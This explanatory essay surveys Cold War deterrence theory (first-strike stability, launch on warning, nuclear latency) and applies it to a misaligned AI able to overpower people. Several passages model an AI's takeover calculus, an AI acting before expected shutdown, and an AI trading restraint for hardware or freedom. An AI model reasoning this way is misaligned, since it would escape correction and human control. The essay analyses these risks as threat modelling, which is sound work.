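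In a 1967 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of these would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. (The Systems Analysis Office had estimated that only 200 warheads would destroy a larger share of industry, another sign of how rough these numbers were.) To keep the damage below that level, the Soviet Union would have had to stop more than 80 percent of the alert weapons. If the United States had doubled its alert force, that share would have risen to more than 90 percent.

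Even a fairly successful first strike gains the attacker little. Suppose it cuts the number of warheads that will arrive in retaliation from 200 to 100. By the Systems Analysis Office's estimates, the share of the attacker's industry destroyed would fall only from 72 to 59 percent, and the share of its population killed from 21 to 15 percent. Halving the retaliation would therefore reduce the damage by only roughly a fifth or a quarter.

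Bundy thought far less than McNamara's standard would be enough to deter an attack. Boyd (2016) quotes his view that a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one city of one's own country would be recognized beforehand as a "catastrophic blunder". In the 1950s, people with similar views called their position minimum deterrence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) summarized it, without sympathy, as "you can't blow a man's brains out twice". By this reasoning, if 500 hydrogen bombs could devastate the Soviet Union, it did not matter that the Soviet Union might have 5,000. The article attributed the theory's popularity to the fact that it kept defense budgets down.

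If an attacker is unwilling to lose even one city, it has to be sure of destroying every weapon, which is much harder than destroying almost all of them. In the earlier example of 100 silos, with two warheads aimed at each and a 90 percent chance of success per warhead, B kept about one missile on average. Each silo had a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, so the chance that no missile survived was 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. With three warheads per silo, that chance rises to about 90 percent, but A still runs a one-in-ten risk of losing a city or more.

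Even these figures overstate A's chances, because a design flaw could affect every warhead at once, and B might detect the attack and launch its missiles before the warheads arrive. Aiming more warheads at each silo helps with neither problem, and A cannot rehearse the attack on B's real forces to find other problems. Jervis notes in his reply to the roundtable that American planners could not safely assume that their own sensors and weapons would work as well as intended and the Soviet ones as badly as hoped. Soviet planners had to assume that they would, so the same uncertainty that discouraged an attacker could leave the defender feeling exposed.

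### What the theory concedes

The argument holds only while retaliation is possible. Brodie wrote in 1946 that the bomb would "clearly encourage aggression" if a country could use it without fear of substantial retaliation in kind. He was especially worried that one country would secretly build bombs while the others kept an agreement not to. Jervis's theory includes the same condition. It holds that nuclear war is unwinnable when neither side can prevent retaliation by striking first, and that the existence of nuclear weapons does not guarantee this.

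Glaser therefore thinks the theory does not fully apply when one side lacks an assured retaliatory force. The United States might gain a bargaining advantage over a small nuclear power such as North Korea, but he thinks trying to use that advantage would be very risky unless Americans had perfect protection. Waltz had more faith in small arsenals. He argued in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, that only nuclear weapons can dissuade the United States from imposing its will on other countries.

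The condition was less secure between the superpowers than Jervis had supposed. Austin Long, another contributor to the roundtable, describes a memorandum from the 1980s by a senior adviser to the Soviet defense ministry. It estimated that the Soviet land-based missile force could hit 80 targets in retaliation, rising to 150 by 2000, against a calculated requirement of 200. Long concludes that mutual assured destruction can weaken after it has been established. Jervis accepted much of this and admitted that he and Waltz had simply assumed that both sides had secure forces and could easily keep them. But he did not accept that this undermined his political conclusions, because leaders on both sides still treated all-out war as an unimaginable disaster. By Bundy's standard, even 80 targets is a great many, though it was far below the Soviet requirement.

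The two governments did not consistently believe the theory, either. Milne (2017) examined archival evidence in *Hope Springs Eternal* and found that neither superpower ever settled on the view that mutual vulnerability would last. Each kept trying to escape it with new weapons or new strategies. Jervis acknowledged a tension, since he would not have needed to urge the theory on American leaders if they had already been following it. This is more of a problem for the theory as a prediction of what governments buy than for the claim that what they bought gave them little they could use.

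Nitze and Jervis would have agreed that the ability to disarm the other side completely matters. They disagreed about whether lesser advantages matter when the other side can still retaliate. Jervis's theory therefore does not count against the claim that an AI system could overcome all human opposition, because that claim already assumes that nothing like a second-strike capability would survive. The theory is relevant only if people could still do serious harm to the AI's goals after it had moved against them.

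Even then, its reassuring result may not apply to AI. A few surviving missiles can be enough because each one can destroy a city, but a few surviving police forces, or a single power station still under human control, might do very little to an AI with copies elsewhere. The prize could also be much larger. Jervis compared something like control of West Berlin with the destruction of a country, whereas an AI might gain about as much from a successful takeover as it would lose from a failed one. If v and c are both 1,000, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 50 percent. An AI that expected people to shut it down anyway would also have RAND's reason for not waiting, and would accept even more risk.

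Brodie also conceded only that impunity would encourage aggression, not that it would make it certain or settle the outcome. When he wrote, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and he observed that it was relying on its reputation for being benign and its obvious weariness of war to keep other countries calm.

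## The case that a disarming capability makes war more likely

Jervis assumed that both superpowers could keep their retaliatory forces safe. Albert Wohlstetter argued that in the early 1950s the United States was failing to do so. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, he led a study of where the Strategic Air Command should base its bombers, and found that they were poorly protected and crowded onto a few overseas bases. His colleague Alain Enthoven, in a commentary in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of Wohlstetter's papers (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), writes that after a Soviet attack on the bases there would have been no Strategic Air Command.

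American doctrine at the time assumed a long bombing campaign like those of the Second World War, but with bigger bombs. Wohlstetter's team thought the bombers' job was to deter an attack, which they could do only if enough of them would survive one. Enthoven credits this work with the idea of a second-strike capability. A follow-up report in 1956 added that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence.

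Wohlstetter took the argument to a wider audience in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which he wrote in 1958 and published in *Foreign Affairs* the next January. He attacked the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides had made a general war nearly impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had 10,000 warheads and a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, he put a bomber's chance of surviving an attack of that size at about one in a million.

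Surviving was also only one of six things a retaliatory force had to do. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defenses, and destroy its targets even if the enemy had built shelters or evacuated people. The chances of success at each step multiply, so if 1,000 bombers have an 80 percent chance at each of the last five steps, about 330 complete their missions. If only a tenth survive the attack and the other chances stay the same, about 40 do.

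Wohlstetter wrote a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and he expected the Soviets to become able to deliver a vastly larger attack with little warning. The feared Soviet lead in missiles never appeared. He also assumed that Soviet planners would choose the attack that suited them best. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning that no retaliatory force is automatically safe than as a description of what Soviet leaders could have done in 1960.

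Enthoven adds that vulnerable bombers could provoke an attack as well as give it a chance of succeeding. The United States was threatening to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with an all-out nuclear attack. If Soviet leaders believed the threat during a crisis, their least bad option might be to destroy the bombers before they took off.

### The burglar and the householder

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), examined this problem in general terms. In its example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think that the burglar thinks so. Either could then shoot in self-defense.

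In a simple model, fear of being attacked can be enough to make a state strike first. Suppose the state loses nothing if there is peace, a if it strikes first, and b if it is struck first. If it puts the chance of being attacked at q, its expected loss is q × b if it waits and a if it strikes, so it does better to strike when q is greater than a/b.

If the opponent's forces would survive an attack, striking first is almost as bad for a state as being struck. Suppose the harm to the state is 90 if it strikes first (a) and 100 if it is struck first (b). It should then strike only if it is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If its first strike would disarm the opponent, a might fall to 20, and a suspicion of just over 20 percent would be enough. The threshold falls even though the state still prefers peace to any war and its opponent may be no more hostile than before.

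In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the critical risk and used it to show how a weapon meant to deter an attack could invite one. His example was a plan to put medium-range American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Few would survive a Soviet first strike, so they would add little to the retaliation, but they could do enormous damage if the United States fired them first. If the missiles raise a for the Soviet Union from 80 to 82 and b from 100 to 160, the Soviet critical risk falls from 80 percent to about 51 percent. The missiles would also make an American first strike more attractive, so Soviet leaders would have more reason to expect one.

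If A can disarm B but B cannot disarm A, only A's threshold falls steeply. B has more reason to fear an attack, but little to gain by starting a war, because A's retaliation would be almost as bad as A's first strike. B is more likely to prepare to launch its missiles at the first sign of trouble.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling found it surprisingly difficult to build a model in which two rational players' fears of attack grow by themselves, with each player more likely to attack because the other is more afraid.

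In his version, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack zero. Each side also has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, perhaps by mistake or because its leaders are irrational. If each chance is 20 percent, neither side chooses to attack, because neither has enough reason to and both know this. Fear of the other's fear gives neither side a further reason to attack. If one side's chance rises above 50 percent, the other should attack in self-defense. The first side knows this, so both attack. This threshold is one minus the value of a successful surprise attack, so it would be only 20 percent if a successful surprise were worth 0.8 and being surprised −0.8.

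The spiral does appear if people act from nervousness. Suppose each side has a 2 percent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and fear adds half of the other side's total chance of attacking. Both sides then settle at 4 percent (2 plus half of 4). If fear instead adds nine-tenths of the other side's chance, both settle at 20 percent, which is the threshold in the earlier example. The danger is five times as great, although neither side has become more hostile.

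Schelling found that a calm government could produce the same effect with its warning system. The system can misidentify bombers as seagulls or seagulls as bombers, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that expects an attack will want to respond on less evidence. Its rival then has more reason to fear a mistaken launch and may make its own system more sensitive. Both would be safer if they required more evidence, but such an agreement would be hard to enforce because neither can observe how long the other will wait to be sure.

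*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* raises a serious historical objection to this argument. American strategists of the 1950s took Pearl Harbor as their model of a surprise attack and thought mobilization timetables had forced governments into the First World War. The paper disputes both readings. Before Pearl Harbor, the United States had demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its conquests, and the American and Japanese governments both understood that this made war very likely. The attack surprised the Americans mainly because of its target. Most historians now think the war of 1914 resulted from deliberate political decisions.

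This is good evidence against the idea that vulnerable weapons often cause wars by themselves, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they make war more likely once a political dispute has become dangerous. Neither Japan in 1941 nor any European power in 1914 could have hoped to destroy most of an enemy's ability to fight in half an hour.

Another objection is that a disarming capability could prevent the crisis. Herman Kahn argued that if the United States could strike first with bearable losses, the Soviet Union would avoid provocations that might trigger a strike. Builder thought the United States needed this advantage more than the Soviet Union did, because the two differed in their vital interests and conventional forces. Ellsberg opposed pursuing it. He thought it might well make Soviet leaders more careful about starting a crisis, but would also make them more afraid in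 a crisis they had not started, such as one that began with an uprising in Eastern Europe or a false alarm.

### An index of first-strike stability

Near the end of the Cold War, a group at RAND tried to measure these incentives for actual forces. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. Kent and Thaler developed the method in a 1989 report, *First-Strike Stability*, which defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as having a motive to strike first in a crisis. By that definition, a state that doesn't intend to attack can still cause instability if its forces make its rival think it does.

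Multiplying two states' ratios of a to b is one way to get a single figure for the pair. If a is 90 and b is 100 for both states, the result is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If each can disarm the other and both ratios are 0.2, the result is 0.04. A result near 1 means that neither state gains much by going first. The index is useful for comparing forces, but it can't give the probability of war because it doesn't include how likely the two states are to have a crisis.

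Kent and colleagues concluded that the superpowers' forces in 1988 were not unduly unstable. They also found that reducing the number of weapons alone would do little for stability and might make it worse, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more than the total. Schelling had similarly argued that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual answer about limits on missile numbers.

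Suppose a state needs ten surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker needs about 2,160 missiles to reduce a force of 400 to ten, but only about 340 to reduce a force of 100 to ten. Reducing the state's force to a quarter of its size therefore cuts the required attack to less than a sixth. If an agreement limited both sides to 100 missiles, a cheater would need about 240 hidden ones to carry out this attack, compared with 1,760 under a limit of 400.

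Missile defenses can also weaken stability, even though they destroy nothing on the other side's territory. A defense that can stop 50 warheads makes little difference against an attack with 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and only 60 warheads come back, it may stop most of them. The defense therefore reduces the damage from retaliation much more than the damage from a first strike. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged that stability was robust at the time but would generally suffer if either superpower deployed nationwide defenses in competition with the other's missiles.

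### Fighting before the balance changes

Two governments can see each other's intentions perfectly and still go to war because one is getting weaker. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain such wars as a commitment problem, in which the side that is stronger today cannot rely on the other to honor a bargain after their positions change. Unlike Schelling's problem, this one can develop over years.

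Suppose two states are bargaining over a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, but would win one in the second period with only probability p′. The winner of a war now keeps the prize for both periods, so fighting now is worth 2p to the declining state, ignoring the cost of the war.

If the declining state waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the declining state can expect only what it could win by fighting then, p′. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p′ to the declining state, which fights now if its expected payoff from doing so, 2p, is greater than that, or equivalently if 2p − p′ > 1.

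If a state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.8 to 0.2, fighting now is worth 1.6 to it and peace at most 1.2, so it fights. If the chance will fall only to 0.7, peace can be worth 1.7, and both sides prefer some bargain to war.

To prevent the war, the rising state in the first example could give the declining state the whole prize in the first period and promise it 0.7 of the prize in the second, which would make peace worth 1.7 to the declining state. But in the second period the declining state could get only 0.2 by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over 0.7. Both sides know this in advance. The rising state's leaders may be sincere, but they cannot bind their successors, and no court could enforce the promise. It would help if they could limit the growth of their power instead, since keeping p′ at 0.6 or above in this example would remove the reason for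 war.

Even a small shift in power can lead to war if the new balance is expected to last. If the second period were three times as long as the first, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would be enough, because fighting would be worth 3.2 (four times 0.8) and peace at most 3.1 (1 plus three times 0.7).

A higher cost of fighting makes preventive war less likely. In the first example, if war would cost the declining state more than 0.6, it would do better to take the whole prize for one period and nothing afterward than to fight. A rival's secure second-strike force therefore makes preventive war very unattractive. Preventive war becomes more likely again if the declining state can disarm its rival now but will lose that ability when the rival's submarines are ready. The danger is smaller if a state only expects to become vulnerable itself, because attacking now would still bring retaliation. The model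 does not show whether states with a disarming advantage have used it. Some writers have applied the same model to AI and humanity.

### Launch on warning

A state with vulnerable missiles can also launch on warning, firing them after its sensors detect an attack but before the enemy warheads land. The attacker would then hit empty silos and suffer the retaliation it had hoped to prevent. In the earlier model, this would raise *a* from 20 back toward 90.

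Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) record the American debate over this policy. New radars in the early 1960s were expected to give about 15 minutes of warning, and satellites later improved on that. According to a 1975 RAND report, missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. With 15 minutes of warning, that would leave about eight for officials to check the evidence, reach the president and get a decision. Unlike bombers sent up on warning, missiles could not be recalled.

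According to a witness, Robert McNamara was furious when an Air Force general cited launch on warning as a reason to buy warning satellites. He said the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. Harold Brown thought in 1970 that launch on warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive" to the Soviet Union, and as Carter's defense secretary he supported adding a variant called launch under attack to the war plan. Paul Nitze, who worried about vulnerable silos more than almost anyone, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

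Nitze feared a false alarm during a crisis, when leaders would be most inclined to believe it and acting on it would be most dangerous. Suppose that in a quiet month there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a real attack, which the system would certainly detect, and a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm. An alarm would then have only about a 9 percent chance of being real. In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack at one in 100, and the same alarm from the same equipment would seem about 91 percent likely to be real.

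American commanders received a false alarm on November 9, 1979. That fall William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued unsuccessfully for dropping launch under attack from the war plan. He thought the warning systems could not reliably show that American missiles were under attack, and he pointed out that those missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty.

The Reagan administration tried to keep the deterrent benefit without committing itself to launching. It said in a directive that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about it. That could work quite well against a calculated attack. If Soviet planners saw an even chance that the silos would be empty, a would be halfway between 20 and 90, and the threshold would be 55 percent. The policy gave less protection against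 an accident, since the missiles still had to be ready to launch within minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became the policy's best-known critic, argued that launch on warning later became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy too. With both countries prepared to launch on warning, a mistaken launch by one would be a real attack that the other could detect and answer.

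### Making retaliation safe

The safer remedy is a force that does not have to be launched early. Ellsberg recommended replacing exposed weapons with ones that would survive an attack but would not greatly improve the American ability to strike first, such as missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile land missiles. Schelling thought that a weapon that could hurt only people, and could not damage the enemy's striking force, gave its owner no incentive to attack first. By this reasoning, an inaccurate missile on a submarine is more stabilizing than an accurate one in a silo, even though the inaccurate missile is useful only for destroying cities.

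Each remedy had problems. Wohlstetter noted that the average American bomber flew only about 4 percent of the time in 1956, although many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air. Keeping a third of them up would have been extremely expensive, and flying more often with armed bombs would have made an accident more likely. Moving missiles around Europe by truck would have caused political trouble with the allies. Submarines at sea were much harder to attack, but the United States later gave them the Trident D-5, a missile accurate enough to threaten military targets. This made Soviet silos less safe and left the American force as safe as before.

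The same incentives gave rivals a reason to cooperate. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, presented agreements against surprise attack as a way for enemies to improve their own defenses together. Schelling suggested elsewhere that a rich state might even pay to make its rival's warning system more reliable. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

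The superpowers came closest to this approach in 1972, when they agreed to restrict missile defenses and limit their offensive missiles. Restricting defenses helped protect both sides' ability to retaliate. But the agreements did little to stop either side from improving its missiles, and both spent heavily on doing so. Over the next decade, the United States invested in accuracy, speed and stealth. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe. Its mobility made it harder to destroy, a quality American negotiators had called stabilizing, but its deployment helped bring on the last major crisis of the Cold War.

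## Influence from nuclear weapons not yet built

Nitze, Jervis and Schelling were arguing about weapons that their owners could launch within minutes, but some governments have sought similar benefits from weapons they had not built. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that other countries could prevent this by leaving it in peace. Yugoslavia had nuclear reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium, but no bomb.

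A state like this, which could build nuclear weapons but has not, has nuclear latency. One close to building a weapon is called a threshold state. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a chapter of Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms*, begins with Kukoč's warning. A latent state has no nuclear weapon to use, so any influence it gets from its program has to come from the program's effect on bargaining.

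### From uranium to a bomb

To build a nuclear weapon, a state has to obtain fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), make it into a working bomb, and fit the bomb to a missile or an aircraft. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually with gas centrifuges. Uranium for power reactors is typically enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and uranium for weapons usually to over 90 percent.

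A civilian enrichment program is closer to a bomb than its enrichment percentages make it look. A batch of natural uranium with one kilogram of uranium-235 in it also contains about 142 kilograms of uranium-238, which the plant has to remove. At 4 percent enrichment only 24 of those kilograms are left, and at 20 percent only four. A state that enriches uranium for its power stations has already removed more than four-fifths of the unwanted material. The centrifuges' work isn't exactly proportional to the weight removed, but most of it does come early in the process. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be chemically separated from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant.

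Fuhrmann considers getting fissile material by far the hardest part of building a bomb, because a state that has enough of it can make a crude weapon with relative ease. Countries have taken about ten years on average to produce significant quantities. Of the 18 that tried to develop centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and Iran needed 21 years to get a large plant running. He therefore counts a state as latent if it has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Latency is partial if the plant makes only laboratory quantities and full if it can make enough for at least one bomb. In a review of Fuhrmann's book, Lodgaard counts 13 countries that reached partial latency, ten that reached full latency and ten more that built weapons.

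Breakout time, the usual measure of how close a state is to having a nuclear weapon, is the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, starting from its existing stocks and machines. In February 2023 CNN reported an American defense official's estimate that Iran could do this in about 12 days. The figure doesn't include the time needed to turn the material into a weapon and put it on a missile, and it doesn't account for any secret plants or for whether the country's leaders want a bomb.

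In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Japan could have at least a crude nuclear device within a year. That estimate was for a finished explosive, whereas the 2023 estimate for Iran was only for the material to make one, so the two don't show that Iran was thirty times closer to a bomb than Japan had been.

### Threatening to build one

Kukoč was threatening to acquire a weapon, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. The threatened punishment is that other countries would have to live with another nuclear power. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt used the same threat in 1961, when he said Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. In a talk at UCLA (2024), Fuhrmann quoted a Japanese defense official who thought Japan would probably start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even if the missile had no nuclear warhead.

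This threat is fairly believable when the state faces serious danger, because states often start weapons programs after a bad scare. China did so after its confrontation with the United States over the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55. The threat is much less believable over small matters. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody expected Japan to build a bomb in response.

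A latent state can also threaten to build and use a weapon during a war. The writer Jonathan Schell proposed in 1984 that the nuclear powers dismantle all their warheads and rely on this threat, since each could rearm if another attacked. Kenneth Waltz objected that states would race to rearm, and that the first to finish would have a brief advantage it might be tempted to use. Latent arsenals could then create the same instability in a crisis as vulnerable missiles do.

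The delay is a serious weakness even without such a race, because an attacker may win before the weapon is ready. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and immediately began a crash program to produce a bomb by April 1991. The American-led ground attack began on February 24 and was over in four days. The program still had some effect on General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces and worried that Iraq might already have a nuclear device. Fuhrmann, borrowing a phrase from earlier writers, calls this deterrence by doubt. It avoids the problem of delay, since the attacker can't be sure that there will be one, but it did not prevent the war with Iraq.

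Adversaries also have to notice that a state could build a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks Belgium and Argentina were about equally close to one in the early 1980s. Argentina had an active enrichment program that worried other governments. Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, and there is no sign that anyone thought much about a Belgian bomb.

### Getting paid to stop

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) examines a more ambitious use of latency, in which a state asks for something in return for not building a weapon. Its examples include both allies and enemies of the United States. Italy used its civilian nuclear program to press for more military help. North Korea threatened in the early 1990s to produce plutonium unless it received energy assistance. Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 for relief from sanctions.

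Some of these attempts backfired. South Korea tried to acquire a plutonium plant in the early 1970s to stop American troops from leaving. The American ambassador wrote in 1975 that going ahead would put the two countries' entire security and political relationship at risk.

Volpe (2023) argues in *Leveraging Latency* that such bargaining works best at an intermediate level of latency. The other side must believe that the state will build a bomb if its demands are refused and won't build one if they are met. Technical progress makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder. Volpe studies Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and finds that a state's bargaining position is best around the point where it becomes able to produce fissile material.

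State B's leverage over state A can fall as the threat grows. Suppose a bomb in B's hands would do 100 units of harm to A. The most A would offer for B's restraint depends on how much a deal would reduce the chance that B gets a bomb.

| B's program | Chance of a bomb if A refuses | Chance of a bomb after a deal | Most A would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| Intermediate | 60% | 10% | 50 |
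| Advanced | 95% | 70% | 25 |

The advanced program frightens A most, but A gets little for its money because B will probably build the bomb anyway.

Fuhrmann doubts that the promise must get so much weaker. An advanced state can join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admit inspectors and avoid work on nuclear explosives. If these steps lowered the 70 percent in the last row to 20 percent, the deal would be worth 75 to A, and B's leverage would be greatest just short of a bomb. Volpe accepts that agreements can signal restraint, but thinks that a convincing signal requires too great a sacrifice once a state has produced fissile material.

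This disagreement arises partly because Fuhrmann and Volpe study different demands. Fuhrmann focuses on deterrence, where the latent state wants others to leave things as they are, while Volpe focuses on states that want something new. A government may accept a neighbor's enrichment plant but be unwilling to make concessions in return for the neighbor's restraint. Volpe's evidence also comes from a few cases in which it is difficult to separate the effect of a plant from the effects of other issues under negotiation.

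### Counting disputes

Larger comparisons have produced conflicting results. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) assembled a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012, and identified 31 countries that had at some point been able to build nuclear weapons. They reported preliminary evidence that such latent states were less likely to be the targets of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

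Two years later Mehta and Whitlark, using a different research design, found no sign that latency protected states from violent disputes. Latent states were more likely to start disputes, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

The difference between these studies fits poorly with the theory of latent deterrence. A threat to build a bomb should be most credible when the danger is serious, so latency should prevent violent attacks more reliably than minor incidents. But the early evidence of a benefit came from a measure that also counted minor incidents.

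However, states do not acquire these plants at random. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, found that security concerns, including long-standing rivalries, explained the spread of latency better than energy needs did. If threatened states are the ones that build the plants, they will get into more disputes than other states even if the plants deter some. Simply comparing states with and without plants could then hide a deterrent effect.

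In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) tries to address this problem by examining what changes when a state becomes latent. One test measures how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. It compares the change after one rival acquired a plant with the change over the same period in similar pairs without a new plant. Fuhrmann also separates states that were racing to build a bomb from those that were not.

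He reported at UCLA that when the new latent state was not racing for a bomb, the rivals' positions grew 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least six years. When it was racing for one, their positions grew 10 to 32 percent less similar. Latent states that showed restraint also had fewer international crises. Those that did not faced a significant risk of preventive attack and set off arms races.

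These results explain how latency could help some states even though it looks useless on average. But researchers have to decide which programs were restrained, often using documents that the state's rivals never saw. Restraint may also result from better relations as well as cause them, since a government on better terms with its rival has less reason to race for a bomb. And voting more alike at the United Nations is a much smaller change than giving up a planned attack.

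Openness about nuclear facilities may matter too. In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to latent states whose facilities were in the open. Openness may have reassured American officials, or they may have been trying to gain influence over a program before it produced weapons.

### Japan and Iran

Japan is the usual example of a state that benefits from latency without making demands. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections, and no serious analyst thinks it has a bomb. But two former Japanese defense ministers described its nuclear capability as a deterrent. According to Volpe, Japanese officials also bargained with it during the Cold War, threatening to keep their civilian program free of restrictions to press the United States to return Okinawa. Whitlark and Mehta think Japan's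 open civilian program helped it obtain substantial American military and economic aid after 1972.

Iran also said it wanted only civilian nuclear power, but it had hidden some of its facilities and worked on a weapon. According to Volpe, the exposure of those facilities forced Iran to negotiate to avoid a preventive attack, and its negotiators then tried to get as many concessions as they could. In a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted limits on its program in return for sanctions relief and kept some enrichment.

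The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later exceeded the agreement's limits. Both sides of such a deal have a commitment problem, because the latent state may build the bomb after receiving concessions, and the other side may withdraw them once the danger has receded.

Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former Iranian president, once predicted that mastering the production of nuclear fuel would make an attack on Iran "foolhardy". Fuhrmann argued more carefully for a similar conclusion. An advanced program has many sites, some possibly secret, and scientists who can rebuild what an enemy destroys. Iran had put its Fordow enrichment plant about 300 feet below a mountain. Bombing a working plant might also spread radioactive material. He thought that once such plants were running, it might be too late to attack them without unacceptable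 consequences.

Fuhrmann argued at a May 2025 session that nuclear latency might suit many states better than an arsenal, according to *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary from SMA, a program that advises the US military. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22, striking Fordow and two other sites.

The attacks are strong evidence that a large, buried enrichment program does not protect a state by itself. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that restraint would have protected Iran. The US director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel's government said it was acting against an imminent danger, and the United States joined the attacks despite the American assessment. Iran's promises were hard to believe because of its past concealment and its stock of uranium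 enriched far beyond what its power reactor needed.

The attacks also made Iranian restraint harder to verify and gave Iranians who wanted a bomb a stronger argument. In early July, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. Fuhrmann's point about scientists still applied, since bombing can destroy centrifuges but not the knowledge needed to build more.

Japan and Iran differ in much more than their nuclear policies, so the comparison can't show that restraint alone kept Japan safe. The United States has promised to defend Japan. This alliance discourages attacks and reduces Japan's need for a bomb, which makes its promise not to build one easier to believe.

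### When a promise is worth more than a bomb

The earlier table left out A's option of attacking. Suppose that by bombing B's plants, A would lose 20 and still face a 30 percent chance that B built a bomb, for a total expected loss of 50. If B had the intermediate program, A would concede up to 40 for a deal, because the remaining 10 percent risk would bring its expected loss to 50. If B had the advanced program, A would attack even if B offered its restraint and asked for nothing in return, because the remaining 70 percent chance of a bomb would be an expected loss of 70.

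If B could convince A that the chance of a bomb after a deal was only 10 percent, A would again pay up to 40, even though B's plants and its ability to build a bomb would be unchanged. The same capability, one step short of a weapon, can therefore bring B either concessions or an air raid, depending on whether A believes that B will stop.

A misaligned AI that could defeat human opposition but had not tried to would also be one step short of using its capability. It might be able to get more hardware or freedom in return for holding back. But its promise would be much harder to check than B's. Inspectors can measure a stock of uranium and seal a plant, and a state that breaks its promise still has to build the weapon, which gives others some time to notice and respond. An AI might only need to decide to act. Years of good behavior would be weak evidence about that decision, because AIs with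 very different goals can behave equally well.

Japan's promise is easier to believe because Japan has little to gain by breaking it. People could trust an AI for the same reason only if they knew enough about its goals to tell that it had little to gain from taking over.

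## The case that an AI's ability to prevail settles the outcome

Some writers on AI think that people would have little left to decide once a misaligned AI became strong enough to defeat them. The AI might go on writing software and answering questions for years, and nobody need notice a difference. On this view, the decisive event would already have happened. The argument runs roughly as follows:

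1. An AI has goals that conflict with what people want.
2. If it tried to take control of the world, it would probably succeed.
3. People could neither stop the attempt nor reverse it afterwards.
4. Therefore, what happens next depends on the AI's choice.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. If an AI with entirely benign goals could take over whenever it liked, the future would still depend on its choice. The first premise explains why that dependence is alarming, because under it the AI has a reason to choose badly.

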